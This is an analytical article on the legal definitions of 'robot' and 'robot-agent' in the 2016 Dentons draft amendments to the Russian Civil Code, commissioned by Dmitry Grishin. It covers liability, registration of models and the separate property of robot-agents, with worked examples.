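# The definitions of "robot" and "robot-agent" in Dmitry Grishin's 2016 draft law

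## Who wrote the draft and where it was meant to fit in Russian law

In December 2016 the law firm Dentons drafted amendments to the Russian Civil Code, the statute that governs property, contracts and compensation for harm, to cover robots. Under the draft, an ordinary robot is property. A robot can also become a "robot-agent", which has its own assets, takes on obligations in its own name and pays its debts from those assets. A robot gains this status only after its manufacturer has entered the model in a state register and its owner has publicly announced the change.

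The client was Grishin Robotics, an investment company that the Russian internet businessman Dmitry Grishin founded in 2012. Grishin had co-founded the internet company Mail.ru and was still its chief executive when he put up $25 million for the fund. The fund was meant to back young companies making mass-market robots in fields such as transport, entertainment and health care, according to The Moscow Times' *Grishin Funding Robotics* (2012).

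Two Dentons lawyers, Vladislav Arkhipov and Viktor Naumov, wrote the draft law. Grishin commissioned it and spoke for it in the press. Both lawyers also taught at St Petersburg State University, and Naumov headed the firm's Russian practice in intellectual property, information technology and telecommunications. In 2017 they printed the amendments in full, with a commentary, in *Искусственный интеллект и автономные устройства в контексте права* ("Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Devices in Legal Context"). Some accounts come close to calling Grishin the author. EWDN's *From EU to Russia, lawmakers call for robot legislation*, citing the business daily Vedomosti, reported that he had "proposed" a draft law. Kremlyov and Vimyatnina, in *Legal aspects in the legislation of robotics*, credit him with introducing the concept and with likening robots both to animals and to companies.

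### A text written to start a discussion

The draft had no official standing. Arkhipov and Naumov offered it as a starting point for scholarly and practical debate, and wrote that they were not presenting it as a document lawmakers could use directly in that form. Gadzhiev (a judge of Russia's Constitutional Court) and Voinikanis likewise note in *Может ли робот быть субъектом права?* ("Can a Robot Be a Subject of Law?", 2018) that the drafters' final aim was an expert discussion, not a change in legislation.

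The trade report *Global giant ponders role of Russian robots*, in TheLawyerMag, says that the firm had helped a government draft regulations, and that the government aimed to enact them "early next year", which would mean early 2017. This is almost certainly a mistake, because it conflicts with what the authors wrote, and the same report later explains that Grishin Robotics commissioned the document, mainly to start a discussion. The timing is also wrong. In February 2017 the speaker of the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, spoke of robot laws that might arrive as early as 2022, as EWDN reported.

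The draft was sent to scientific and academic institutions for comment. In a September 2017 press release, Dentons (2017) described it as a "concept" that had set off a debate on systematic regulation. That same year, the firm's lawyers wrote a Model Convention on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence, a draft of international rules that, according to Dentons (2018), built on the work for Grishin.

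Arkhipov and Naumov had reasons for writing a law before anyone in government had asked for one. Legislation on cars and aircraft came late, they argued, and legislation on the internet came as a series of patches. On robots Russia had only fragments: some amendments to the Air Code about drones, and an industrial standard on robot terminology in force since January 2016. They proposed two signs that the time for general rules is near. One is that disputes over harm done by robots could become common. The other is that autonomous machines are leaving the specialised settings in which they began. A computer-controlled machine tool may hardly differ in principle from a robot, but it works in a factory, apart from the public both physically and legally, whereas a delivery robot shares the pavement with everyone else. (Of the two fatal accidents they cite, the crash of a Tesla on Autopilot fits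 this reasoning much better than the death of a worker at a Volkswagen plant, which happened in just the kind of closed setting they had in mind.)

They made more modest claims about legal personality for robots, the most striking part of the draft. They thought the question was quite likely not yet pressing in practice, and defended raising it mainly as a way for legal theory to address it before it became pressing.

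The article ends with a plan for the legislation that might come afterwards, in four stages:

1. The state settles its priorities for robotics and adopts a policy document on developing the industry, with a part on law.
2. Parliament passes a framework law, perhaps under the title "On Robotics in the Russian Federation". It would classify robots and their uses, set out the rights and duties of manufacturers, sellers, possessors and users, provide for the registration of models, and fix the criteria for treating a robot as especially dangerous.
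3. A package of amendments brings the existing statutes into line, among them the Civil Code, the Criminal Code, the Code of Administrative Offences and the laws on consumer protection, road safety and health care.
4. Ministries and agencies adjust their own regulations.

Amendments to the Civil Code belong to stage three of this plan, so the draft came out of order. The drafters did this deliberately, choosing a simplified model that changed only civil law. They planned to add a special law on robotics and changes to administrative and information law after the debate. As a result, the draft repeatedly refers to "robotics legislation" that did not exist. That legislation was to settle how the register works, what the owner's public announcement must contain, on what further conditions a robot-agent's legal capacity begins, pauses or ends, and even what a robot is.

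Arkhipov and Naumov's own summary of the bill lists a classification of robots by use (household, medical, transport and so on) and rules on who may have access to a robot's information systems, but the printed amendments contain neither. Both fit the framework law of stage two, which Arkhipov and Naumov were still drafting when the article appeared.

### The Civil Code terms behind the draft

The Russian Civil Code divides its subject matter into persons and objects. Persons hold rights and owe duties. Objects, such as a flat, a sum of money or a car, are what those rights concern, and they cannot hold rights or owe duties themselves.

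The legal term "person" covers more than human beings. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis trace the word to the Latin *persona*, an actor's mask, and compare the legal concept to an entrance ticket to the world of law. Humans have this ticket, and so do legal entities, which are organisations, such as companies, that the law treats as persons. A company can rent an office and own the furniture, and if it stops paying the rent, the landlord can sue it, even though a human being signs every document for it. The landlord can usually claim only against the company's assets, not its shareholders'. Lawyers call assets that are set apart from the owner's other assets and used to pay debts "separate property". Much of the draft applies this arrangement to a machine.

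Legal personality is the standing to hold rights and duties in one's own name, while legal capacity is the range of rights and duties that a given person may have. For example, a bank and a bakery both have legal personality, but only the bank may take deposits. The drafters wanted robot-agents to have a limited form of legal personality, so they restricted their legal capacity to the kinds of activity that a state authority permits.

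The difference between an owner and a possessor matters whenever someone has to pay. The owner has title to the robot, and the possessor is whoever lawfully uses it, whether as owner, under a lease or on some other legal ground. If a leasing company buys a delivery robot and rents it to a hospital, the leasing company is the owner and the hospital is the possessor. If the hospital buys the robot itself, the hospital is both. The draft requires written and registered contracts between the owner and possessor of a robot-agent, and it treats the owner as the possessor where there is no such contract. It also allows one robot-agent to possess another.

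A representative makes contracts in someone else's name, and those contracts bind the person represented. When a sales assistant sells a coat, for example, the shop, not the assistant, owes the customer the coat. Robot-agents could represent their owners or possessors in this way, but they could also make contracts on their own behalf, so the other party would need to know which they were doing.

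The last term is "source of increased danger." A person who causes harm ordinarily pays for it only if at fault, but under Article 1079 of the Code the possessor of a source of increased danger pays even without fault. The term covers activities and objects that are dangerous even when handled carefully, and the standard example is a car. An injured pedestrian does not have to show that the driver made a mistake, which is an advantage when the driver is a program whose mistakes are hard to reconstruct. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis date the rule to the first Soviet Civil Code, of 1922, and name Alexander Goikhbarg, who helped draft the code, as the rule's initiator.

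### The layout of the draft

The draft has three articles. The first amends Part One of the Civil Code, the second amends Part Two, and the third contains provisions that are not part of the Code.

| Provision | Where it would sit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 5.1 (Articles 127.1 to 127.8) | Part One, rules on persons | Robot-agents: the concept, the possessor, liability, representation, management, legal capacity, protection of their interests, self-regulation of the industry |
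| Article 138 | Part One, rules on objects | Robots as property; a ban on building in features known to be for harming people |
| Paragraph 4 of Article 1079 | Part Two, liability for harm | When a robot is a source of increased danger, and who pays |
| Article 3 of the amending law | Outside the Code | An interim definition of "robot"; an exclusion for certain software; the Government as the responsible authority |

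Article 3 provides an interim definition of "robot" that would apply only until a special law on robotics came into force. The new Article 138 leaves the term's meaning to that future law, so without Article 3 the Code would have had rules about robots but no definition of one. The interim definition is based on a device's ability to act without full human control. Article 3 excludes programs that are not part of a separate device built to act physically on its own, so a trading program on a server would not be a robot, however independently it traded.

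The draft places robots on both sides of the Code's main division, among the objects in Article 138 and, for some robots, among the persons in Chapter 5.1. Until a robot's model is in the register and its owner has made the announcement, whatever it does counts as an act of its possessor. Afterwards it can acquire rights and duties itself, but it remains an object that someone owns and may lease out. The addition to Article 1079 addresses this overlap by treating a robot-agent as property for the purposes of liability for dangerous objects, unless it is itself the possessor of other robot-agents.

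Some descriptions of the draft differ from the text that Arkhipov and Naumov printed, most importantly on how far the law on legal entities would apply to robot-agents. TheLawyerMag reported a general clause under which that law could apply by analogy to dealings with robot-agents. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis similarly say that the rules on legal entities would apply by analogy where the robot-agent is a party to a contract, and the rules on property where it is the thing being traded. The printed text has a much narrower clause, Article 127.5(2). Under it, only the rules on a legal entity's highest governing body (in a company, the shareholders' meeting) apply by analogy, and only to the actions of whoever manages the robot-agent. A general clause could have filled many gaps that the narrow one leaves open. For instance, a court might have applied the rules on insolvent companies to a robot-agent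 that ran out of money.

Early accounts also mention criminal law. Kremlyov and Vimyatnina list four situations in which Grishin thought prosecution appropriate, including building a robot to commit offences and switching off the function that keeps it from harming people. The printed amendments create no crimes. The closest provision is the ban in Article 138, which carries no penalty of its own, and the four-stage plan leaves the Criminal Code for later. It is unclear whether the four situations come from an earlier version or from Grishin's wider ideas about what the law should contain. From here on, "the draft" means the text printed in 2017.

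## The robot as a kind of property, compared with animals

Article 3 of the draft defines a robot as a device that can act, determine its actions and assess their consequences, using information from its surroundings and without full human control. A machine that does not meet this definition is an ordinary thing, and none of the draft's rules on robots apply to it.

### Which machines are robots

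The definition depends on what a device can do, so a self-driving car remains a robot even while a human is steering it. The table applies the definition to that car and to three simpler machines.

| Device | Determines its own actions | Assesses their consequences | Uses information from its surroundings | Works without full human control | Robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, it switches the heating on and off | Only if measuring the result is enough | Yes, the temperature | Yes, between changes of the setting | Unclear |
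| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes, it chooses its route | Probably, if it plans ahead | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Remotely piloted drone | Mostly no, the pilot does | Mostly no, the pilot does | Yes, though largely for the pilot's benefit | No, while the pilot is flying it | Probably not, unless it can also fly itself |
| Self-driving car | Yes | Yes, it predicts how other road users will move | Yes | Yes | Yes |

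The requirement to assess consequences is the hardest to interpret. A thermostat turns the boiler on, measures the temperature and turns the boiler off once the room is warm. If checking the result of an action is enough, the thermostat qualifies, and so does a refrigerator. Some writers on artificial intelligence accept a definition this broad. The Moscow lawyer Gennady Uvarkin (2026), in *Автономия лица и автономность систем искусственного интеллекта* ("Autonomy of the Person and Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Systems"), cites a view that even a thermostat or a virus is an "agent" because it senses its environment and acts on it without help. But if a device has to predict the results of several possible actions and choose between them, the thermostat doesn't qualify, and neither does a cheap robot vacuum cleaner that just turns round when it hits a chair leg.

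The drafters probably meant prediction, since a law on robots would be of little use if it also covered refrigerators. But prediction is hard to verify. One car may brake for a pedestrian because its software has forecast a collision, while another may brake because it has learned to do so when it detects similar images, without forecasting anything. The two cars look the same to the pedestrian, so it would take an expert to tell which one counts as a robot.

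Other definitions avoid this problem. *Defining 'robotics' for legal responsibility* (Ivanova, Arzhilovskiy and Kalashnikov, 2025) compares several, including wordings from South Korea, Australia and the European Parliament, which rely on sensing, autonomy or physical action and don't mention consequences. It also describes the "sense-think-act" formula common in English-language writing, in which a robot has a sensor, an algorithm that governs its reaction, and some way of affecting the outside world. The draft's definition is close to this formula but also requires the robot to assess consequences.

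"Full" control is also unclear. The word implies that a robot can be under partial control, but the draft does not set a limit on how much. A drone pilot, for example, fully controls the flight path, while software adjusts the speed of each rotor many times a second. The draft also leaves unclear whether the power to intervene counts as control. If it does, a self-driving car whose driver can grab the wheel at any moment is not a robot, and neither is an automatic vacuum cleaner with an off switch. A court would have to supply its own reading, and the most workable one is that a human has full control when he or she decides every movement that matters to people nearby.

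Many drones can also return to their starting point if they lose the pilot's signal. Since the definition depends on what a device can do, such a drone might count as a robot even while a pilot is flying it. By contrast, the da Vinci surgical system may not be a robot under Arkhipov and Naumov's own definition, because a surgeon steers its instruments from a console, yet they mention it as a sign of how far robotics has come.

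### The technical standard

Russia already had a technical definition of a robot when Dentons wrote the draft. GOST R ISO 8373-2014, *Robots and robotic devices* (Federal Agency for Technical Regulation and Metrology, 2014), set the vocabulary for robots in industrial and non-industrial settings. It was the Russian version of a 2012 international standard, which defines a robot as a powered mechanism that is programmable in two or more axes, has a degree of autonomy, and moves within its environment to perform its intended tasks.

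This definition is mainly about mechanics, while the draft's is about decisions, so the two classify some machines differently. A thermostat is plainly not a robot under the standard, because it has no axes along which to move. A factory arm that repeats the same weld all day is a typical industrial robot, but its status under the draft is doubtful. Ivanova and colleagues point out that many industrial robots follow a preset path and cannot adapt to changes, and such a machine hardly determines its actions from information about its surroundings.

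*Robots and robotic devices* (2019) replaced the 2014 edition and was itself replaced by the 2023 edition. According to Ivanova and colleagues, the current text describes a robot as a programmable mechanism with a degree of autonomy, built for movement, handling objects or positioning. It has a separate category, "robotic device", for machines that lack some property of a robot, such as remotely controlled manipulators. The draft law has no such category, so a remotely piloted drone either meets the definition of a robot or gets no special treatment.

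The standard's wording would have suited the drafters poorly, because they wanted rules for machines whose behaviour their users do not fully direct, and the number of axes has little to do with that. A better definition might have combined physical movement, from the standard, with independence, from the draft, and left out the assessment of consequences.

Ivanova and colleagues report that the Russian government, in its 2020 policy concept on artificial intelligence and robotics, considered uniform terms unnecessary because the field changes quickly and rigid definitions could hinder regulation. In *Harmonization of Robotics Legislation as a Factor in Technological Cooperation*, Begishev and Kiiko (2026) find that Russian federal law still does not define "robotic system", and they consider such gaps a serious difficulty for those who apply the law.

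### Programs without a body

Article 3 excludes software unless it is part of the information system of a separate device, and that device must be intended, at least in part, to perform physical acts autonomously. The Russian for "physical acts" here is *фактические действия* ("factual acts"), a term lawyers use for acts such as carrying a parcel, as opposed to legal acts such as signing a contract.

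The rules do not cover a chatbot on a phone, because the phone, though a separate device, is not built to act physically by itself. They would also not cover a 2026 software agent that makes purchases for its user, no matter how much of the choosing it did. Russian financial regulation has since treated stock-trading programs, or "trading robots", in a similar way. Uvarkin notes that a 2021 Bank of Russia directive classes trading robots for investment advice as computer programs used by an adviser, and that they evidently send orders to the broker in the client's name.

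Arkhipov and Naumov do not explain the exclusion, but they cite the argument that robotics is the first field to combine data processing with the power to cause physical harm. If physical harm is the main concern, it makes sense to leave out programs that cannot cause it directly. They also cite a prediction that the distinction between a robot and an agent with artificial intelligence will fade as technology develops.

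The line between a robot and separate software is already hard to draw when the program and the machine are in different places. When a server in one city steers delivery robots in another, the rules cover the server's software if it belongs to the robots' "information system", but not if it is a separate service that the robots use. The printed amendments do not settle which applies, though the authors' summary of the bill lists remote and distributed information systems among the bill's subjects.

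### Article 138 and the rule on animals

The draft's main rule on ordinary robots, Article 138, follows the model of Article 137, the article on animals immediately before it in the *Civil Code of the Russian Federation, Part One*. Both articles apply the general rules on property unless the law provides otherwise, and both add a prohibition. Article 137 forbids cruel treatment of animals that is contrary to the principles of humanity, and the draft's Article 138 forbids building into robots functions known to be intended for harming people. The number 138 was available because the legislature had repealed the old Article 138 from 1 January 2008.

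The draft never mentions animals, so the comparison rests on this shared pattern and on Grishin's public statements. Kremlyov and Vimyatnina, citing a 17 December 2016 article on the news site Meduza, report that he made the comparison because artificial intelligence has no emotions but, like an animal, can act independently.

Under the general rule, a robot can be bought, sold, leased, pledged or inherited like a car or a cow. This part of the draft is conventional. According to Begishev and Kiiko, the prevailing view in Russian legal scholarship is that robots are only objects.

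The prohibition in Article 138 has the same place as the one in Article 137, which restricts what owners may do to their animals, but it protects other people rather than the robot. It restricts what people may build into robots, in software as well as hardware, and applies to anyone who creates, services or operates the machine. A repair shop that installed a harmful function would therefore break the rule, as a manufacturer would.

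The ban covers only robots "of civil purpose", which leaves out military ones. Its first part applies only to functions known to be intended for harm, so a kitchen robot with a sharp knife is lawful. A security robot that sprays intruders with pepper gas is a harder case, because the spray is meant to hurt people and the article makes no exception for self-defence. The second part covers functions intended for other breaches of Russian law, which could include a household robot designed to record its owner's guests in secret.

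Grishin's four cases for criminal prosecution, all absent from the draft, would have gone further. As Kremlyov and Vimyatnina report them, they are:

- building a robot to commit offences;
- switching off the function that prevents it from harming people;
- building a robot without such a function;
- building a robot without realising that someone could use it to harm people.

Only the first case resembles the ban in Article 138. The second and third assume that every robot must have a protective function, whereas Article 138 only forbids harmful ones. (The English text of these two cases refers to a function of "infliction of harm", which makes sense only if it means protection against harm.) A delivery robot that can't detect pedestrians would satisfy the article, but its maker could go to prison under Grishin's list. The fourth case would punish a lack of foresight and is very broad, since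 someone could use almost any robot to hurt somebody.

Grishin also said that his concept drew on Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from a 1942 short story. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Article 138 turns part of that law into a rule for the people who make and run robots. It omits inaction, so nobody would breach it if a care robot did nothing while its patient choked.

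### When a robot is a source of increased danger

The draft treats only some robots as dangerous. Under the proposed paragraph 4 of Article 1079, a robot is a source of increased danger if its design or the settings of its information system make harm more likely because a human cannot fully control it. The drafters took this wording almost unchanged from a 2010 ruling of Russia's Supreme Court, which applied it to activities in general. In the Russian text, a pronoun still agrees grammatically with "activity", the word used in the ruling, instead of "robot".

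The formula works less well for robots than for activities in general. Lack of full control helps to distinguish dangerous activities from ordinary ones, but it does little to distinguish dangerous robots, because all robots operate without full control by definition. The test then depends almost entirely on whether harm is more likely, and the draft does not specify what to compare the robot with.

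A robot vacuum cleaner would presumably count as safe. A self-driving car is already a source of increased danger, because the existing article lists vehicles. The new paragraph would matter most for machines in between, such as a heavy delivery robot on a crowded pavement. Since the test includes the settings of the information system, an update that raised the robot's top speed could make it a source of increased danger without a change to the hardware.

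Once a robot is in this category, the existing rules in the *Civil Code of the Russian Federation, Part Two*, favour the injured person. The possessor must pay compensation unless he or she proves that an irresistible outside force or the victim's intent caused the harm. If the victim was grossly negligent, a court may reduce the compensation, but it may not refuse it entirely for death or injury to health. If two such robots collide and hurt a passer-by, their possessors are jointly liable to that person. The ordinary rules of fault apply to the damage to each other's robots.

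A possessor can also escape liability by proving that the object left his or her possession through someone else's unlawful act. This is fairly easy to apply to a stolen car. But a hacker could take control of a robot without removing it from the hospital that leases it, and the draft does not settle whether the robot is then still in the hospital's possession. This could be a common dispute for connected machines.

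Ivanova and colleagues argue instead that the person responsible for harm caused by a remotely controlled device is fairly easy to find. It is usually the developer, the maintenance operator, a user who broke the operating rules, or an outsider who seized control. But they think responsibility for harm caused by a robot depends on how independently it acted, so they would distinguish full from partial autonomy, and a robot working alone from one working with a person.

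The draft makes neither distinction for ordinary robots. Its test is simpler for the victim, but it can put the whole cost on a possessor who had little influence over the machine. Ivanova and colleagues' approach could divide the cost more fairly, but it would require a technical inquiry into each accident.

### How far the comparison with animals holds

Grishin's comparison with animals works well for robots that move independently. If a dog runs into the road without being ordered to and injures a cyclist, the cyclist claims against a human being. The draft likewise counts an ordinary robot's acts as those of its possessor. However, it models the stricter liability on liability for cars. Article 1079 lists vehicles, machinery, high-voltage electricity, explosives and poisons among its examples, but not animals.

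An animal also has no manufacturer. Breeding and training shape a dog's behaviour, but nobody programs it or changes it with a software update. This is why a ban on harmful functions makes sense for robots and has no counterpart in Article 137.

The comparison between robots and animals is weakest on the reasons for protecting animals. Uvarkin treats animals as a special kind of property and points to a 2018 federal law that recognises their capacity for emotion and physical suffering. The law bans animal fights, for example. Russia's Supreme Court has also accepted that owners can be compensated for mental suffering caused by an animal's death. Uvarkin gives even more weight to another reason, that humans are moral creatures with a duty to treat all living things humanely. Neither reason applies to a delivery robot, which is not alive and, as Grishin said of artificial intelligence, has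 no emotions. The draft therefore does not ban cruelty to robots, and an owner may take one apart for scrap.

Atabekov, in *Legal Analysis of the Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence*, also doubts the animal model, but as a way for artificial intelligence to gain legal personality. The paper examines lawsuits in which campaigners asked courts in the United States, Argentina and elsewhere to recognise apes and other animals as persons. Most of these lawsuits failed, but that does not count against Article 138, which uses animals as a model for property.

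Uvarkin's account of animal protection even supports that use. He argues that people can have a legal duty to treat animals well without the animals having any rights. Article 138 likewise imposes duties on the people who build and run robots but gives the robots no rights.

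## The robot-agent: its own property, its obligations and the state register

Chapter 5.1 of the draft models the robot-agent on a company and defines it largely in words from the Civil Code's definition of a legal entity.

### The definition and its model

Under Article 48 of the *Civil Code of the Russian Federation, Part One*, a legal entity is an organisation that has separate property, meets its obligations from it, can hold rights and duties in its own name, and can sue and be sued. Article 127.1 repeats all 22 words of the Russian text on property, rights and duties in the same order, going by the extract from the Code reproduced by the Higher School of Economics (2015). Arkhipov and Naumov acknowledge the parallel and say they had in mind the theory that legal entities are creations of the law.

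| | Legal entity (Articles 48, 49 and 56) | Robot-agent (Articles 127.1, 127.3 and 127.6) |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | An organisation | A robot that its owner's decision and its design intend for civil-law dealings |
| Property and debts | Has separate property and pays its obligations from it | Same words |
| Rights and duties | Acquires them in its own name | Same words |
| Going to court | Can be claimant or defendant | Can take part in civil proceedings "in cases established by law" |
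| Start of legal capacity | Entry of the organisation in the register | Registration of the model, then the owner's public announcement |
| Permitted activities | For most companies, anything the law does not forbid | Only those that the state authority allows |
| Liability of those behind it | Founders do not pay its debts, with some exceptions | Owner and possessor pay, up to the property they have handed over |

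The copied passage ends just before the words about going to court. A company can always sue or be sued, but a robot-agent can take part in court proceedings only where a law provides for it, and the draft names no such situation. A supplier might therefore be unable to sue a robot-agent over an unpaid invoice, and would presumably have to claim against the owner or possessor instead.

Even where a law let a robot-agent take part in proceedings, only its owner, whether a human or a company, could represent it. Article 127.7 applies this rule in court and before the police or any other body that requires a human to take part. If a hospital leased a robot-agent, the leasing company, not the hospital, would have to defend it in a lawsuit, even if the hospital ran it every day and the company knew nothing about the dispute.

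The drafters also left Article 153 of the Code unchanged. It defines transactions as acts of citizens and legal entities, and a robot-agent is neither. A court would probably treat Chapter 5.1 as an exception, since the chapter would otherwise have little effect.

### Gaining and losing the status

To be a robot-agent, a robot needs a suitable design and an owner who wants it to have that status. If a vacuum cleaner cannot place orders or take payments, its owner cannot make it a robot-agent by declaring it one.

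The manufacturer first enters the model in the state register. One paragraph of Article 127.1 requires manufacturers to register models of robot-agents, while another makes registration voluntary. The two paragraphs are compatible if registration is required only for robot-agent status. A manufacturer that doesn't want its robots to become robot-agents can choose not to register the model, and its customers then cannot obtain the status for them.

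The owner then publicly announces that a particular machine has begun to operate as a robot-agent. The robot's legal capacity starts at that moment, and until then its acts count as those of its possessor. Two identical delivery robots could therefore differ in legal status, with only one of them able to be a party to its own contracts while the other is treated as equipment.

The status can also end without any act by the owner, if the robot's model is removed from the register. The owner is then liable to third parties for what the robot does, subject to any contract with the possessor. Because the entry covers a model, removal would affect every robot of that model at once. The draft does not list grounds for removal, limit the owner's liability afterwards, or specify what happens to the robot-agent's separate property or earlier debts.

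Modifying a machine has a milder consequence. Article 127.5 forbids owners and possessors to alter the model described in the register, and anyone who does must keep the robot-agent out of operation until the register reflects the change. Since manufacturers register the models, an owner who fitted a larger cargo box might have to wait for the manufacturer to cooperate.

### What a robot-agent may do

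Article 127.6 limits robot-agents to the kinds of activity that the state authority permits, and the authority may add restrictions within a single activity. It could, for example, allow robot-agents to deliver goods but not medicines. Under Article 49 of the Code, the state may restrict a company's rights only in cases and by procedures set by law, and the company may challenge the decision in court. Chapter 5.1 contains no equivalent safeguard for robot-agents or their owners.

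Within these limits, a robot-agent can trade for itself or represent its owner or possessor. To make it a representative, the owner or possessor must publicly announce its authority to represent them and place an electronically signed record of that authority in the robot's information system. They must also let the other party see the scope of the authority before making any contract. Without the announcement and the record, the robot-agent acts on its own behalf.

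The rule for human staff is different. Under Article 182 of the Code, a cashier's authority can be evident from the surroundings, so a customer can assume that the cashier is selling for the shop. If a robot-agent sold coffee in the same shop without a signed record, customers could easily miss that the robot-agent itself was the seller and that any claim they had would be against its assets.

A human or company still manages the robot. By default this is the immediate possessor, who manages it by changing the settings of its program, database or information system and may bring in others at his or her own risk. Raising the robot's spending limit would count as management, but changing its functions would not. The two may be hard to tell apart when a single setting unlocks a new function.

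Each robot-agent must also have an emergency function for legal conflicts that it cannot resolve. For example, if a supplier says it delivered 100 boxes but the robot-agent counted 90, the supplier can activate the function. This suspends their dealings until the last human or company to own or possess the robot steps in. Anyone who activates the function without good reason must pay for the resulting losses. Article 127.7 sets no deadline for stepping in, so a slow response could leave the supplier waiting for its money.

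Article 127.8 would let industry bodies write standards and codes of conduct that bind owners, possessors and the robot-agents themselves. Someone could enforce such a code directly by changing a robot's settings, which is impossible with a human trader. The article does not specify who would make the change.

### A delivery robot with 500,000 roubles

Suppose a leasing company owns a delivery robot-agent, and a hospital possesses it under a registered contract. The hospital has given the robot-agent 500,000 roubles to trade with. Arkhipov and Naumov do not discuss such a case, so how the rules apply depends on how one reads their articles.

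| What happens | Who pays | Up to what sum |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The robot-agent owes a supplier 800,000 roubles under a contract in its own name | The robot-agent, from its separate property | 500,000 roubles; the supplier loses 300,000 |
| (b) It injures a pedestrian at a cost of 800,000 roubles, and it is a source of increased danger | The hospital, as possessor | The full 800,000 roubles |
| (c) It causes the same injury, and the hospital proves that a manufacturing fault was the reason | The manufacturer | The full 800,000 roubles |
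| (d) It runs up the 800,000-rouble debt before the owner's announcement | The hospital, as possessor | The full 800,000 roubles |

Article 127.3 limits the liability of a robot-agent's owner and possessor to the property they have handed over to it. For example, a hospital leases a robot-agent and hands over 500,000 roubles to it, while the leasing company hands over only the robot. If the robot-agent then orders goods for 800,000 roubles on its own behalf, the supplier cannot recover the other 300,000 from the hospital or the leasing company. Strict liability under Article 1079 doesn't apply, because the draft excludes contracts that a robot-agent makes on its own behalf. If the robot-agent had ordered the goods as the hospital's representative, the hospital would owe the full price.

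In the case of the injured pedestrian (b), the draft treats the robot-agent as property, and the possessor pays under Article 1079 even without fault. The possessor's liability is not limited to the 500,000 roubles. Under Article 1083 of the *Civil Code of the Russian Federation, Part Two*, a court could reduce the sum in view of the possessor's means if the possessor were a private individual, but not if it were a hospital.

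The answer is less certain if the robot is too light and slow to count as a source of increased danger. Article 127.3 applies Article 1079 to cases connected with the robot-agent's "legal nature as property", but Article 1079 covers only sources of increased danger. If a court applied the general limit instead, the pedestrian would receive 500,000 roubles, unless the hospital was itself at fault, for example for ignoring a warning about the brakes. Under that limit, a pedestrian could recover less for the same injury if the law considers the robot safer.

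Under the printed text of the draft law, the owner or possessor of a robot is liable from the start, and escapes liability only by proving that the grounds for it arose from the actions of whoever developed, made or serviced the robot. That person is then liable regardless of fault. TheLawyerMag reported the reverse order, in which the owner and possessor become responsible once responsibility has passed to them from the manufacturer or maintainer.

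This fills a gap in the existing law. Article 1095 of the Code makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective goods, even to people who did not buy them, but only if the goods were acquired for consumption rather than business. The leasing company bought its robot for business, so the pedestrian could not rely on that article.

But the same rule can also leave the pedestrian worse off. The possessor of an ordinary dangerous robot must compensate the victim first, even if the manufacturer is at fault, and then try to recover the money. The possessor of a robot-agent can use the manufacturer's role as a complete defence, which leaves the pedestrian to claim from a manufacturer that may be bankrupt or abroad.

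The defence may also be very wide, since it requires the developer's "actions" rather than a defect. In a sense, every decision a robot makes results from its developer's actions. A court would probably insist on a specific error, because otherwise possessors would hardly ever have to pay. The defence also covers contract debts. If the hospital proved that a programming error had made the robot-agent order far too much, the supplier could arguably claim its missing 300,000 roubles from the developer.

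**The early debt (d).** An order placed before the announcement counts as the hospital's own, even if the model is already in the register. A difference of one day could therefore cost the hospital 300,000 roubles. The leasing company, as owner, makes the announcement, so the hospital depends on it to act promptly.

### Who owns the 500,000 roubles

Under Article 127.1 the robot-agent "has" separate property, but Article 127.3 refers to property that the owner or possessor still owns and has transferred into the robot-agent's possession or use. The difference would matter if the hospital became insolvent. If the money belongs to the robot-agent, the hospital's other creditors cannot claim it, but if it still belongs to the hospital, they may be able to take it before the supplier does.

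Russian law already has organisations whose separate property belongs to someone else. Article 48 mentions state and municipal enterprises and institutions, whose founders keep property rights over their assets. The two articles of the draft would be consistent if a robot-agent held property in the same way. But the Code gives these organisations special rights of economic or operational management over the assets they use. A robot-agent would have only "possession" or "use", and the draft does not specify whether its creditors or its owner's would have priority.

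Roman law has an older parallel. Rybin (2025), in *Правосубъектность искусственного интеллекта в свете концепций римского права* ("Legal Personality of AI in View of Roman Law"), points to the slave, whom the law treated as property but who could still be a party to obligations. A Roman master could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to trade with. The master still legally owned the fund, and people who had dealt with the slave could generally claim from the master up to its value.

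The limit in Article 127.3 can be read in two ways. Suppose the robot-agent has already spent 200,000 of its 500,000 roubles on services that it has used up. If the limit is the value originally handed over, the hospital must top up the remaining 300,000, and the supplier gets 500,000. If the limit is whatever property is left, the supplier gets only 300,000. The second reading fits the wording better, because the article refers to property that the hospital still owns.

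Although the robot-agent's delivery fees come from customers rather than from its owner or possessor, they should still be part of its separate property under Article 127.1. A robot-agent that had earned 300,000 roubles on top of its original 500,000 could then pay the supplier in full. But the draft has no rule against withdrawing money, so the hospital could apparently empty the account the day before the bill fell due. A court would have to rely on general principles such as good faith to stop it.

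The supplier probably can't claim the robot itself either. Anisimov (2026), in *Правосубъектность роботов* ("Legal Personality of Robots"), lists as one argument for comparing robots with legal entities that a robot is itself valuable and so has an asset base. This argument fails under the draft because the machine belongs to its owner. A supplier who sees a robot worth two million roubles might assume that its value secures its debts, but only the money in the account is available to pay them.

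Anisimov also reports the fear that a robot with legal personality but no assets would become a "digital scapegoat", leaving injured people unpaid. The draft largely avoids this for accidents with dangerous robots, since the possessor normally pays in full. The fear is more justified for suppliers and other contract creditors. Chapter 5.1 sets no minimum for the separate property, so an owner could announce a robot-agent with one rouble.

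### A register of models

The supplier could not identify such a robot-agent from the register, which lists models. It could show that a type of delivery robot is eligible for the status, but not who owns a particular machine, whether the owner has made the announcement, or how much money the machine holds.

Arkhipov and Naumov present registration mainly as a safety measure. A list of models suits that purpose because machines of one model share a design, which the authority can examine once. A creditor, however, needs information that identifies the individual machine, not just its model.

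The register of companies is more useful to creditors. It identifies each company and gives an address for legal notices. Under Article 51 of the Code, anyone who relies on it in good faith may treat its contents as true, and a company that supplies false data must compensate for the losses. It does not show a company's current bank balance, so a register of individual robots on the same lines would identify the debtor but would not show the supplier whether the 500,000 roubles were still there.

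The registered contracts between a robot-agent's owner and possessor could help a creditor identify both parties if the records were public, but the draft leaves the procedure to the state authority.

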